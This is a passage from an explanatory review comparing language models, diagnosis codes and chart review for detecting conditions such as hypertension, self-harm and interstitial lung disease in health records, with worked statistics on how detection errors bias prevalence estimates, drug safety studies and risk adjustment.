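The team used GPT-4 Turbo in two ways. In one, the model extracted separate findings, such as the eosinophil count, and a fixed rule turned them into a diagnosis. In the other, the model made the diagnosis itself. The team refined the prompts on 200 patients and tested them on the other 100. The codes counted as positive if K20.0, the code for this disease, appeared even once in a patient's record. The published percentages imply these counts:

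| | Development group: cases found (of 56) | Development group: false positives | Validation group: cases found (of 36) | Validation group: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 42 | 7 | 31 | 1 |
| Model's findings plus fixed rule | 49 | 9 | 29 | 2 |
| Model's own diagnosis | 45 | 4 | 27 | 0 |
| Codes or model's own diagnosis | 51 | 9 | 33 | 1 |

In the validation group, sensitivity was 86% for the codes, 81% for the model's findings and 75% for the model's own diagnosis, and every PPV was at least 93%. The codes found two more patients than the model's findings did and four more than its own diagnosis did. The codes found six patients whom the model's own diagnosis missed, and it found two whom the codes missed. McNemar's statistic for the difference between the codes and the model's own diagnosis is 1.1, so that difference could easily be due to chance. In the development group,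 the model was more sensitive than the codes, but the team had tuned the prompts on those patients. Over all 92 cases, the codes found 73 and the model's own diagnosis found 72.

The design helped each method in a different way. Codes from any date counted, even those that doctors entered long after the biopsy, while the model received only clinic notes from the weeks before the biopsy. The model benefited because the fixed rule applied to its findings was the same one the reviewer used for the reference standard.

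The team then ran both methods on another 580 patients who had no reference labels. The codes flagged 173 and the model 158, with 128 in common. Of the 30 patients flagged only by the model, 97% had a raised eosinophil count, compared with 58% of the 45 flagged only by the codes. This difference doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the model had extracted those counts itself and used them in its diagnosis. Some of the patients flagged only by the codes may also have had the disease but been on treatment, which can lower the count. Someone would have to read the 75 disputed charts to find out which method was right more often.

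### Symptoms

Codes did much worse in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, such as cough, fever and loss of smell, in the emergency department notes of patients with COVID-19. Experts wrote guidelines for what counted as each symptom, and pairs of reviewers labelled the notes from their own site, with an average kappa of 0.96. To compare codes, the researchers listed the ICD-10 codes that matched each symptom and checked whether the patient had one of them at discharge.

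| F1 for 11 symptoms | Boston Children's Hospital, 202 notes | 21 emergency departments in Indiana, 308 notes |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 codes | 45.1% | 26.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 81.7% | Not tested |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 94.0% |

Coding rules probably explain much of the gap. American coders generally do not add codes for symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosed disease, and every patient in the study had a COVID-19 diagnosis. Doreen Pike's codes likewise include one for her infarction but none for her tight chest. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how carefully these hospitals code.

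The study's design also favoured the models. The labels recorded what each note stated, and the models read the same notes. The researchers used cTAKES, the concept search program, to pick notes so that even rare symptoms appeared often enough to test. An ordinary sample would contain fewer symptoms, which would probably lower F1 for every method, and it might include more wordings that are hard to recognise with software. These advantages are unlikely to account for a gap of 46 percentage points. An agency cannot rely on codes to count the COVID-19 patients who lose their sense of smell.

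GPT-4 did best with a prompt that listed what to include for each symptom. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the simplest prompt, which was only an instruction to act as a chart reviewer.

### Self-harm, alcohol and drugs

An American coder can use the codes for self-harm only if the doctor has documented that the injury was intentional. Otherwise, the coder often has to record an accident. Stigma and concerns about confidentiality discourage doctors from documenting intent.

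*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) covers 3,828 young people aged 6 to 17 who came to emergency departments in Southern California with mental health problems. Two trained annotators read each record, and child psychiatrists settled their disagreements. Together they found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 46% of visits. The researchers trained classifiers on different parts of the record and tested them on 3,104 of the visits. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or C-statistic), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

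| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Codes and the stated reason for the visit | 0.865 |
| Notes, scored by Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.962 |
| All structured data | 0.965 |
| Notes, scored by similarity to labelled sentences | 0.970 |
| All structured data and Llama's scores | 0.977 |

Llama clearly outperformed the codes, but so did two methods without a generative model. A classifier that used structured data and no notes did as well as Llama. Its data included nurses' answers to a suicide screening questionnaire, drugs given and laboratory tests. The similarity method, which did slightly better than Llama, uses a small text model to match each sentence with others that people have to label first. A hospital with poor codes for a condition should therefore check its other structured data before using a language model.

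The codes were also much less accurate for some children than for others. Their AUROC was 0.902 for girls and 0.817 for boys, but only 0.753 for boys under 13, 0.684 for Hispanic boys under 13 and 0.736 for children with autism. Combining all structured data with Llama's scores raised the AUROC for Hispanic boys under 13 to 0.965. In studies based on codes, adolescent girls account for most of the rise in emergency visits for suicidal behaviour, but the researchers warn that missed cases among younger boys may have exaggerated this pattern.

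In Britain, Humphries, Brett and colleagues compared codes, clinicians and a locally run language model in 2,256 emergency patients aged 16 and over. Yesil Science's *Hospital coding misses half of addiction cases* (2026), a news summary of their preprint, gives the share of visits that each method linked to alcohol, drugs or self-harm:

| | Share of visits | Approximate number of patients |
|---|---|---|
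| Reference standard, settled by human reviewers | 12.1% | 273 |
| Codes | 6.0% | 135 |
| Clinicians | 10.0% | 226 |
| Language model | 15.6% | 352 |

Even if every code was right, the codes found only half of the cases. The model flagged about 79 more patients than the reference standard contains, so at least 22% of its flags were wrong. The summary describes the model as matching or outperforming clinicians, based on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model scored 0.942 for alcohol, against 0.930 for the clinicians, and 0.959 for drugs, against 0.791. Like Youden's index, balanced accuracy ignores prevalence, so a model can score highly and still produce many false positives.

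The summary also includes an estimate that the codes miss 12,890 alcohol, drug and self-harm problems a year, in a department with 105,096 visits. The reference standard found an average of 1.32 such problems per affected patient, while the codes recorded 1.07. Combined with the shares in the table, these averages imply about 10,000 missing problems a year if the codes are right. The estimate of 12,890 may therefore include some of the model's false positives.

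The largest estimate of uncoded self-harm comes from a method that doesn't use clinical notes. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2026) used records of 1,329,120 American veterans, 1.85% of whom had a self-harm code at any time over two decades. The researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional machine learning program, to recognise veterans whose other codes resembled those of veterans with a self-harm code. Their method treats uncoded veterans as a mixture of cases and non-cases and estimates the size of each group, whereas ordinary training would treat them all as non-cases. It also allows for some kinds of self-harm possibly being more likely to be coded than others.

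The program estimated the total at 10.46%. Four reviewers and a psychiatrist then examined the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one from almost every percentage point of predicted probability, and agreed that 39 charts documented self-harm. The program's probabilities for these veterans added up to more than 39, so the researchers lowered all the probabilities until they added up to 39. This reduced the overall estimate to 7.91%, which means the codes captured about 23% of the veterans with documented self-harm (95% confidence interval 18% to 32%).

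The correction may have been too large for veterans with low predicted probabilities, who make up most of the uncoded group. The program's overestimate came mainly from veterans with high predicted probabilities, but the researchers applied the same adjustment to everyone. The published percentages imply that 24 of the 97 charts had a predicted probability below 25%. Based on the predicted probabilities, about three of those 24 should have documented self-harm. All four reviewers found it in three, and at least one reviewer found it in four more.

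The charts were hard to review. Some had more than 500,000 lines, and each review took between 25 minutes and two hours. At least one reviewer missed the evidence in 11 of the 39 positive charts. The reviewers also disagreed about whether punching a wall counts as self-harm, and a language model would also need a rule for this.

### Agreement with the codes

Without chart review, a study can report only how often a model and the codes agree. *Evaluating Large Language model against Structured EHR Diagnoses* (2026), a poster by Pargi, Razzaghi and colleagues for OHDSI, an international network of health data researchers, examines where a language model's answers match the coded diagnoses and where they differ.

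Agreement with diagnosis codes does not measure a language model's accuracy. Even a perfect reader would agree with the 2022 Alberta hypertension codes on only 67% of patients, with a kappa of 0.29. Comparing the two can still help find patients whose charts someone should read.

Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, did read some of those charts. They trained a model on the hospital records of 1.8 million people in eastern Denmark from 2006 to 2016. The model, an older, non-generative kind of language model, takes a patient's notes, drugs and laboratory results and gives every ICD-10 code a score between 0 and 1. They trained it to reproduce the codes that doctors and secretaries had entered, and tested it against the same kind of codes in 270,000 other patients. It matched the whole set of codes exactly in 54.6% of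 cases, and its ten highest-scoring suggestions included 95.5% of the entered codes.

The model did worst on codes that usually appear as secondary diagnoses, such as hypertension, which was secondary in 89.6% of cases. At the standard threshold, the model found 61.3% of the 23,510 cases coded for hypertension. At a lower threshold of 0.1, it found 86.0% and also flagged 25,529 cases that had no hypertension code.

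The researchers read 50 of these uncoded cases. In 74%, the record explicitly mentioned hypertension. Another 10% of the patients were taking blood pressure drugs without a stated diagnosis, and in the remaining 16% the model had inferred hypertension from related conditions or symptoms. If 74% of all the uncoded cases had documented hypertension, the codes missed about 18,900 cases (15,400 to 21,500, using the Wilson interval for 37 out of 50). The codes would then have captured at most about 55% of documented hypertension, since some cases probably had neither a code nor a flag from the model.

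The model's PPV for hypertension at the lower threshold would be about 44% if judged by the codes alone. Counting the explicit mentions in the same 50 charts as correct raises it to about 85%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers saw the model's predictions, with the words that most influenced them highlighted. Two of the researchers also work for Corti, a company that sells medical coding software.

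The low scores show the effect of training a model on incomplete codes. For suicide attempts, the model picked out the right passages, such as explicit mentions of an attempt, but still gave many of these cases a low score. Edin and colleagues conclude that it had learned from its training data both how to recognise a suicide attempt and that coders often leave it out. At the standard threshold, it found only 21.3% of the coded cases. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) found a similar effect with blood tests. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with unrecorded abnormal results than models trained on the test results. A generative model that has not been trained on a hospital's codes avoids this problem, though its prompt still has to define the condition.

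Payment probably influences how many diagnoses Danish hospitals code. They are paid mainly for the primary diagnosis and procedures, and their emergency departments entered a median of two codes per patient. A Boston hospital entered 14, in a system that pays for more of the diagnoses and employs professional coders. A model that improves greatly on the codes in Denmark might therefore add much less in Boston.

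In the Danish study, the problem with the diabetes codes was a lack of detail. The researchers read 50 records of patients coded with unspecified diabetes for whom the model had chosen type 1 or type 2. In 37, the record gave the type, often only once in a long text that otherwise just said "diabetes". In the other 13, the model had inferred type 2 from metformin. The unspecified codes would not affect a count of everyone with diabetes, but a study that used codes to select patients with type 2 diabetes would miss these patients.

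Heart failure shows the opposite problem, where patients have a code but no notes to support it. The model gave a score below 0.2 to 1,312 of the 7,454 coded cases. The researchers checked a sample of 50 of these and found no clear evidence of heart failure in 62%. Applied to all 1,312, that rate gives about 800 patients, or 11% of those with the code. If these patients do have heart failure, no method that depends on these notes could find them. Other patients have a disease that nobody has recorded. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, 19% of participants whose haemoglobin A1c was in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes.

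### Sending only some patients to the model

Language models cost more to run than a search of the codes. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $0.03 per note for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. At that price, processing the average Alberta heart patient's 178 notes would cost more than $5. Using a cheaper method for the easy cases and sending only the uncertain ones to the model would save money.

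Suppose a hospital wants to find hypertension among 1,000 patients like those in Alberta's 2022 cohort. It accepts the 145 patients with a hypertension code as cases, because about 90% of those codes are right. Of the other 855 patients, suppose 400 take a blood pressure drug or have had a high reading, and these 400 include 290 of the 313 uncoded cases. The hospital uses a language model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% to check the notes of only these 400, and counts the remaining 455 as free of hypertension.

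| | Patients sent to the model | Cases found (of 444) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | 0 | 131 | 14 |
| Codes, then the model for every uncoded patient | 855 | 413 | 41 |
| Codes, then the model for uncertain patients only | 400 | 392 | 20 |

Sending only the uncertain patients more than halves the work and the false positives, but loses 21 cases. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate for uncertain patients as for everyone else. That is optimistic, because this group contains the people who take ramipril for another reason, and such drugs probably misled the Calgary model. If specificity in this group were 70%, there would be 47 false positives instead of 20.

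The first step also has to be good at ruling patients out. One suggested use of the veterans' program is to choose which veterans' notes deserve a closer look, by people or by software. But at least three of the 24 low-probability charts documented self-harm, and most uncoded veterans have a low probability, so a search that skipped low-probability veterans could miss many cases. A hospital can estimate how many cases it would miss by reviewing a random sample of the patients it skips.

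A hospital can also use a language model to check patients who already have a code, which is useful for conditions whose codes produce many false positives. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way on 309 cancer patients with a code for the disease.

### Moving to another hospital

A prompt that works in one hospital may do worse in another. Goodman and colleagues tested this on the task of identifying patients who had lived in a nursing home or another long-term care facility in the past year, which has no diagnosis code. Hospitals want to identify these patients because they often carry drug-resistant bacteria. The structured record has a field for where a patient was admitted from, but it identified only 25 of the 76 residents in the first hospital system.

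The researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo and ran it on admission notes from 12 University of Maryland hospitals and from the Johns Hopkins Hospital. They then studied the model's errors at the University of Maryland hospitals, where six of its 21 false positives involved independent living or retirement communities and three involved a plan to move the patient into care later. They revised the prompt to clarify what counted as a positive and tested it at Johns Hopkins, whose notes they had not used in the revision.

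| | University of Maryland | Johns Hopkins, original prompt | Johns Hopkins, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,017 | 1,067 | 1,067 |
| Residents, according to reviewers | 7.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| PPV | 78% | 40% | 52% |

Specificity fell by about five percentage points, but PPV almost halved. Lower prevalence accounts for some of the drop in PPV, because with the Maryland sensitivity and specificity, PPV at a prevalence of 4.5% would have been about 67%. The further drop to 40% corresponds to the lower specificity. The revised prompt removed about 28 of the 69 false positives and missed one more resident.

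Much of the apparent loss may have come from the labels, however. When Goodman and colleagues reread the disputed Johns Hopkins notes, they attributed 35 of the revised prompt's 41 false positives and two of its three missed cases to reviewers' mistakes. Accepting these corrections would raise the revised prompt's PPV from 52% to 93% and the share of residents at Johns Hopkins from 4.5% to 7.6%, almost the same as at the Maryland hospitals. They left the published scores unchanged because they had reread only the disagreements, which favours the model.

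The two sites also differed in their patients and models. The Johns Hopkins patients had all spent time in intensive care, while the Maryland patients were general admissions, and the sites ran different versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effects of these differences. It does show that a team moving a prompt to a new hospital needs to check the new labels as carefully as the model.

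A language model's accuracy does not always fall at a new site. McMurry and colleagues used their Boston prompt unchanged in Indiana, and GPT-4's F1 rose slightly while the codes' F1 fell sharply. Codes can also be less accurate at a new site, because each hospital has its own coding habits.

*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tested a system at three Australian hospitals. The system combines conventional machine learning with a language model that screens triage notes and extracts the evidence for self-harm. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. In new patients, the area was 0.881 at the hospital where they had developed the system. It was 0.879 and 0.816 at the two hospitals where they used the system without retraining, so a system that performs well at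 one new hospital may not do so at another.

The software around a model can also cause problems. At the Maryland hospitals, a safety filter blocked three of 1,020 notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm. This hardly affects a search for nursing home residents, but in a search for self-harm, the blocked notes could be the most relevant.

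## What detection errors do to prevalence estimates, drug safety studies and risk adjustment

Which detection method is better depends on how its results will be used. A researcher studying whether a drug causes a disease can often tolerate a method that misses half the cases, as long as it rarely flags people who don't have the disease. A clinic looking for untreated patients may prefer a method that misses few cases, even if it flags more people without the disease.

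### Working back from flags to prevalence

The Calgary language model flagged 85.1% of heart patients as having hypertension, while the reference labels gave a prevalence of 65.9%. Anyone who knows the model's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can work back from the first figure to the second. The flagged share F consists of true positives and false positives, so if p is the true prevalence:

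F = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

F = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two authors published in 1978:

p = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers. With the Calgary figures, p = (0.851 + 0.326 − 1) / (0.943 + 0.326 − 1) = 0.177/0.269, or about 66%.

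This result was guaranteed in the Calgary patients because the error rates came from the same labels as the 65.9%. The correction is useful in a new group whose prevalence is unknown, but the error rates may differ there. Suppose the model also flags 85.1% of patients at another hospital, where its specificity is 40%. The true prevalence is then 0.251/0.343, or about 73%, but a team that used the Calgary specificity would report 66%.

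The correction divides by Youden's index, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 3.7 for the model (index 0.269) and by 1.4 for the codes (index 0.72). If the codes' specificity were also 7.4 points higher than the team assumed, the true prevalence would be 69% instead of 66%. When most patients have the condition, an error in sensitivity matters more than an equal error in specificity. An error of one percentage point in the assumed sensitivity moves the model's corrected estimate by about 2.5 points and the codes' by about 0.9.

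A low Youden's index also magnifies chance variation in the corrected estimate. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of this estimate grows with one over the square of the index. In a sample of 1,000 new patients, a flagged share of 85.1% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Correction widens this to about 8 points, even if the team knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

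Correcting prevalence estimates for detection errors can make a comparison between hospitals less accurate if the model's error rates differ between them. Suppose two hospitals both have a true prevalence of 65.9%, but the model's specificity is 32.6% at one and 40% at the other. The model flags 85.1% and 82.6% of patients, a gap of 2.5 points. If the team corrects both figures with the Calgary error rates, the estimates become 66% and 57%, and the gap grows to 9 points. Fiedler found the same problem in simulations that compared two AI models graded by a third. When the grader's index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using one set of error rates for both gave a more biased comparison than leaving the grades uncorrected.

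Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the borrowed rates are wrong. At the Calgary specificity, the model flags 67.4% of people without hypertension, so it should flag at least that share of any group. If it flagged only 60% of patients elsewhere, the corrected prevalence would be −28%.

For uncommon conditions, false positives cause most of the error in prevalence estimates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of harmful online posts, shows that the relative error they cause is roughly the false positive rate divided by the prevalence. With the Calgary model, the estimated prevalence of diabetes would be 21% where the true prevalence is 8%, and 15% where it is 1%. According to the same study, the correction for these errors fails if error rates vary between items in a way that the validation sample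 does not reflect. In hospitals, this could happen if a team validated a model on short, simple charts and then applied it to all patients.

Many published validation studies cannot be used for the correction. Campbell and colleagues reviewed 280 studies of administrative data and found that 89% reported PPV but only 59% reported specificity.

### Matching monthly trends

Pan and colleagues found that the monthly shares of patients flagged matched those in the reference labels, but this is weak evidence that the method classified individual patients correctly. If 659 of 1,000 patients have hypertension, a method that misses 130 of them and wrongly flags 130 others gets the prevalence exactly right but misclassifies 260 patients. Even a program that picked patients at random would reproduce the monthly figures perfectly if it picked the true number each month, though its Youden's index would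 be about 0.

The equation for F explains why trends match easily. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the flagged share is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the true prevalence, so any method that is better than chance will follow the trend.

The match can also disappear without warning. Suppose a hospital introduces a note template that mentions high blood pressure in everyone's chart, and the model's specificity falls by ten points. The flagged share would rise by about 3 points even though the patients' health had not changed. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the old specificity would turn this into an apparent rise of almost 13 points in hypertension. An agency that uses a model for surveillance therefore needs to recheck the model's accuracy periodically, particularly after changes to the record system.

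### Charts to read for each case found

In screening and recruitment, someone usually checks each flagged patient's chart before acting. On average, they must read 1/PPV charts to find one true case.

| Search | PPV | Charts per true case |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension in Calgary heart patients, model | 72.2% | 1.4 |
| Diabetes where 8% have it, codes | 79% | 1.3 |
| Diabetes where 8% have it, model | 35% | 2.8 |
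| Diabetes in Calgary heart patients that the codes missed, model | 7% | 15 |
| Rare diseases, median of several algorithms | 3.1% | 32 |

The model saves little reading in the first row, because most of these patients have hypertension and reading every chart without the model would take only 1.5 charts per case. The fourth row is the relevant one for a hospital that already has codes.

The last row comes from *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, which tested rules for finding rare diseases in health records. The median specificity was 99.9966%, so a typical rule wrongly flagged only 34 people in a million. But if a disease is so rare that the rule correctly flags only one person in the same million, a reviewer has to read 35 charts to find that person, which takes more than two working days at half an hour per chart.

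Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged patients and how many there are. *PhenoFit*, a framework for judging whether a detection algorithm suits a new purpose, contrasts two cases. A trial team that plans to mail invitations to everyone flagged needs a high PPV, because a letter about a disease should not go to someone who doesn't have it. A team studying a rare disease will probably favour sensitivity, since the list of flagged patients is likely to be short enough for people to check. Charts per case measures only the work of checking, so a method can have an excellent ratio because it flags a few obvious patients and misses the rest.

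### Why false positives hide a drug's harm

Suppose 10,000 people take a drug and 10,000 similar people do not. The drug triples the risk of a disease, so 300 people in the first group develop it and 100 in the second. The table compares a detection method that misses half the cases but has no false positives with one that finds nearly every case but has some false positives.

| | Flagged, on the drug | Flagged, not on the drug | Apparent relative risk |
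|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 100% | 150 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 97% | 576 | 392 | 1.5 |

Missing half the cases in both groups leaves the ratio unchanged, but false positives add nearly the same number of people to each group and pull the ratio towards 1. *Exploring the potential of German claims data to identify incident lung cancer* gives this as the reason its algorithm favours specificity over sensitivity. The first method's missed cases still halve the apparent number of people harmed (100 extra cases instead of 200), and with fewer cases to count, a study needs more patients.

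If the disease is uncommon, a short formula gives the apparent relative risk, where PPV is the method's value among people not taking the drug:

Apparent relative risk = 1 + (true relative risk − 1) × PPV

The drug increases the number of true positives but not false positives. If the true relative risk is 3 and the PPV is 50% among patients not taking the drug, the apparent relative risk is 2.

### The interstitial lung disease study

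Larghero and colleagues (November 2026) applied this reasoning to interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Some newer cancer drugs can cause it, and it can be fatal. Researchers usually look for it in insurance claims using rules based on diagnosis codes, and have to trade PPV against sensitivity.

The team took 309 cancer patients with a code for the disease at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and two lung specialists decided which of them had it. The team then compared 20 published code algorithms with 12 language models that anyone can download. Each model used the claims, the notes, or both, and received no training for the task. The main measures were PPV and yield, which is the share of the 309 patients whom a method classified as having the disease. The patient counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

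| Method | Information used | Flagged | Confirmed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with the highest PPV | Claims | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Algorithm 4 | Claims | 158 | 102 | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claims | 49 | 44 | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Notes | 152 | 120 | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Claims and notes | 75 | 75 | 100.0% |

Algorithm 4 was the best of the algorithms that do not require a specialist to have entered the code. Over all 36 combinations of model and information, the models' PPV was on average 14.3 percentage points higher than Algorithm 4's. The most useful comparison may be with Qwen3-32B, which flagged almost the same number of patients as Algorithm 4 but found 18 more real cases. Using claims alone, Qwen3-8B matched the PPV of the strictest algorithm and found more than three times as many cases, which matters in practice because many research databases contain no notes.

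The Wilson interval for Qwen3-14B's perfect PPV (75 correct flags out of 75) runs from 95% to 100%. Some of its lead may be luck, because it was singled out from 36 combinations scored on the same patients. At least 120 of the 309 patients had the disease, since Qwen3-32B found that many. Qwen3-14B therefore found at most 63% of the cases.

Larghero and colleagues projected how these errors would affect a drug safety study. They used the odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the outcome is uncommon, and assumed that error rates were the same in patients who took the drug and those who did not. A true odds ratio of 3.0 would appear as 2.67 with the best model using claims and notes, but as 1.07 with Algorithm 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need 591 patients if it used the model and 27,200 if it used Algorithm 4.

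The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the simulated population. By the formula above, Algorithm 4's PPV of 64.6% would reduce a relative risk of 3 to about 2.3. The relative risk would fall to 1.07 only if about one flag in 30 were correct among people not taking the drug. That would happen if the disease were much rarer in the simulated population than among the 309 patients while the specificity stayed the same. In a real cohort of cancer patients, though, most people would have no code for lung disease, so a rule based on such codes would rarely flag them. Specificity would then be much higher than among coded patients, and the language model's advantage would probably be smaller than 46-fold.

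### Cases outside a coded sample

The Boston study included only patients with a code for interstitial lung disease, so it gives no information about patients who had the disease but no code. If uncoded cases were as common as coded ones, even a perfect reader of the 309 charts would find only half of the hospital's cases. Because of this verification bias, *Development and Validation of Algorithms to Identify Individuals With Cutaneous Lupus*, which examined codes for a skin disease, gave less weight to its own sensitivity and specificity estimates.

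A Japanese study, *Development and validation of claims-based algorithms to identify interstitial lung disease*, indicates how many cases such lists may leave out. Specialists found the disease in 30.7% of the cancer patients they assessed, but the prevalence fell to 5.9% when the researchers weighted each patient by how many others that patient represented. In an outside database, their algorithm had a specificity of 99.4% and a PPV of 65.5%, but a sensitivity of only 19.8%. This makes it unsuitable for counting how many patients develop the disease, though it could still help compare two drugs if it misses the same share of cases with each.

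### Comorbidities and the risk of death

Risk adjustment uses detected conditions to predict an outcome such as death in hospital. Lee and colleagues compared three sources of diagnoses in 10,659 randomly selected Alberta adults, 717 of whom died in hospital. They used Phi-4 as the language model.

| Source of diagnoses | C-statistic for death in hospital | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
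| ICD-10 codes | 0.66 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Chart review | 0.71 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Language model | 0.76 | 0.74–0.78 |

Here the codes predicted death less well than the chart review did, whereas in the earlier study of three Alberta cohorts the two did about equally well. The codes in that study also scored much higher, at 0.78 for patients from the same years, so the two studies' statistical models probably differed in other ways besides the diagnoses they used.

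Surprisingly, the language model's diagnoses predicted death better than those from chart review. If the reviewers' labels were correct, the model's extra predictive power must have come from something other than accurate diagnosis. Lee and colleagues suggest that definitions based on the full record can reflect disease severity, as well as social circumstances that codes leave out. For example, a model that flags heart failure only when the notes describe it at length would pick out the sicker patients.

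Prediction may also improve because the model reads notes from patients' last days, which describe failing kidneys, infections and breathing problems. It will then find more conditions in people who die, partly because they are dying. This would bias comparisons of hospitals, because a hospital whose poor care causes infections would seem to have admitted sicker patients, and its deaths would look unavoidable. Analysts can guard against this by giving the model only notes from the first day or two of the stay, or by asking it whether each condition was present on admission.

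Errors in detecting comorbidities also weaken the adjustment. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, studies this in the Cox model, a standard method that relates patients' characteristics to how soon an event such as death occurs. The model estimates hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that the event happens at twice the rate. For a single yes-or-no condition, detection errors multiply the logarithm of the hazard ratio by approximately PPV + NPV − 1, which is the difference in the condition's true prevalence between flagged and unflagged patients.

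In the Calgary heart patients, that factor is 0.67 for the model's diabetes labels and 0.91 for the codes. If diabetes truly doubled the death rate, the estimated death rate ratio would be about 1.6 with the model's labels and 1.9 with the codes. An analyst would adjust too little for diabetes, and some of its effect would remain in the comparison between hospitals or drugs. Dividing the logarithm of the estimated ratio by the same factor approximately reverses the error, although Sondhi warns that the approximation is weakest for yes-or-no variables.

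When an analysis includes several conditions, sensitivity and PPV are no longer enough to determine the bias. If the model wrongly labels heart attack patients as having hypertension because they take ramipril, the analysis will attribute some of the risk from the heart attack to hypertension. Two methods with the same sensitivity and PPV can differ in how often they make such errors. Sondhi therefore asks companies that sell AI-extracted data to publish a table showing how each extracted variable predicts the true value of every other variable. Researchers could then correct their results without seeing the validation charts. The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so it would fail for a model that finds more diseases in patients because they are dying.

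### When errors differ between groups or hospitals

The calculations so far mostly assume that a method makes the same errors for everyone. When it doesn't, the errors can produce apparent differences where none exist.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a serious disease. Of the patients with the disease, 10% die, as do 2% of the others, so each hospital has 44 deaths. A detection method with no false positives finds 90% of the cases at the first hospital, where the notes are thorough, and 50% at the second. An analyst who pools the two hospitals' labels to estimate the risk of death with and without the disease would expect 48 deaths at the first and 40 at the second. The first would then have 9% fewer deaths than expected and the second 11% more, although their care is identical. When the labels come from codes, hospitals that are paid more for recording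 more diagnoses gain the same advantage.

In drug safety studies, a harmless drug can look dangerous if detection errors differ between patients who take it and those who don't. If doctors suspect that a drug damages the lungs, they will order more chest scans for the patients who take it. Suppose a method then finds 80% of lung disease cases in those patients and 50% in everyone else, with no false positives. A drug that has no effect would appear to raise the risk of lung disease by 60%.

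Language software can also be less accurate for some groups of patients. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based program on notes from American veterans with cancers such as lymphoma. For mentions of the main diagnosis, sensitivity was 93% in notes from White veterans and 85% in notes from Black veterans, and PPV was 70% and 60% respectively. Both kinds of error were significantly associated with race. However, the program found more of the mentions of alcohol, tobacco or drug use for Black veterans (76%) than for White veterans (61%). The test sets had only 89 and 106 notes, and many notes contained several mentions, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty.

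Larger language models may perform more evenly across demographic groups. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, published in October 2026, used Llama models to classify symptoms in the notes of patients with an implanted nerve stimulator. The 70-billion-parameter model had a PPV of 95% for both men and women and similar results across racial groups. A 3-billion-parameter model was less consistent, with an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. But some groups were very small (a second dataset included one Asian and two Black patients), so the study could easily have missed important differences.

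Like models, codes can be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. In the Californian study of self-harm, their accuracy was low for young Hispanic boys. Each team has to measure whether a model widens or narrows such differences among its own patients.

### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

The most dependable way to learn a method's error rates is to measure them in the patients under study. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* recommends that validation evidence come from the same data source as the study if possible. Statisticians have developed methods that do this with relatively few human labels by combining them with the model's labels for the other patients.

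One family of methods is called prediction-powered inference, and *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* gives disease prevalence in health records as a typical use. The model labels all the patients, and reviewers label a random sample of them. The estimate is:

Prevalence = reviewers' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all patients − model's share in the sample)

Suppose the Calgary model flags 85.1% of 10,000 new patients. Reviewers read 300 of their charts, chosen at random, and find hypertension in 71%, while the model flags 84% of the same charts. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 71% + (85.1% − 84%), or 72.1%. This equals the model's overall figure minus the 13 points by which it was too high in the sample. The calculation does not require the Calgary error rates to still apply.

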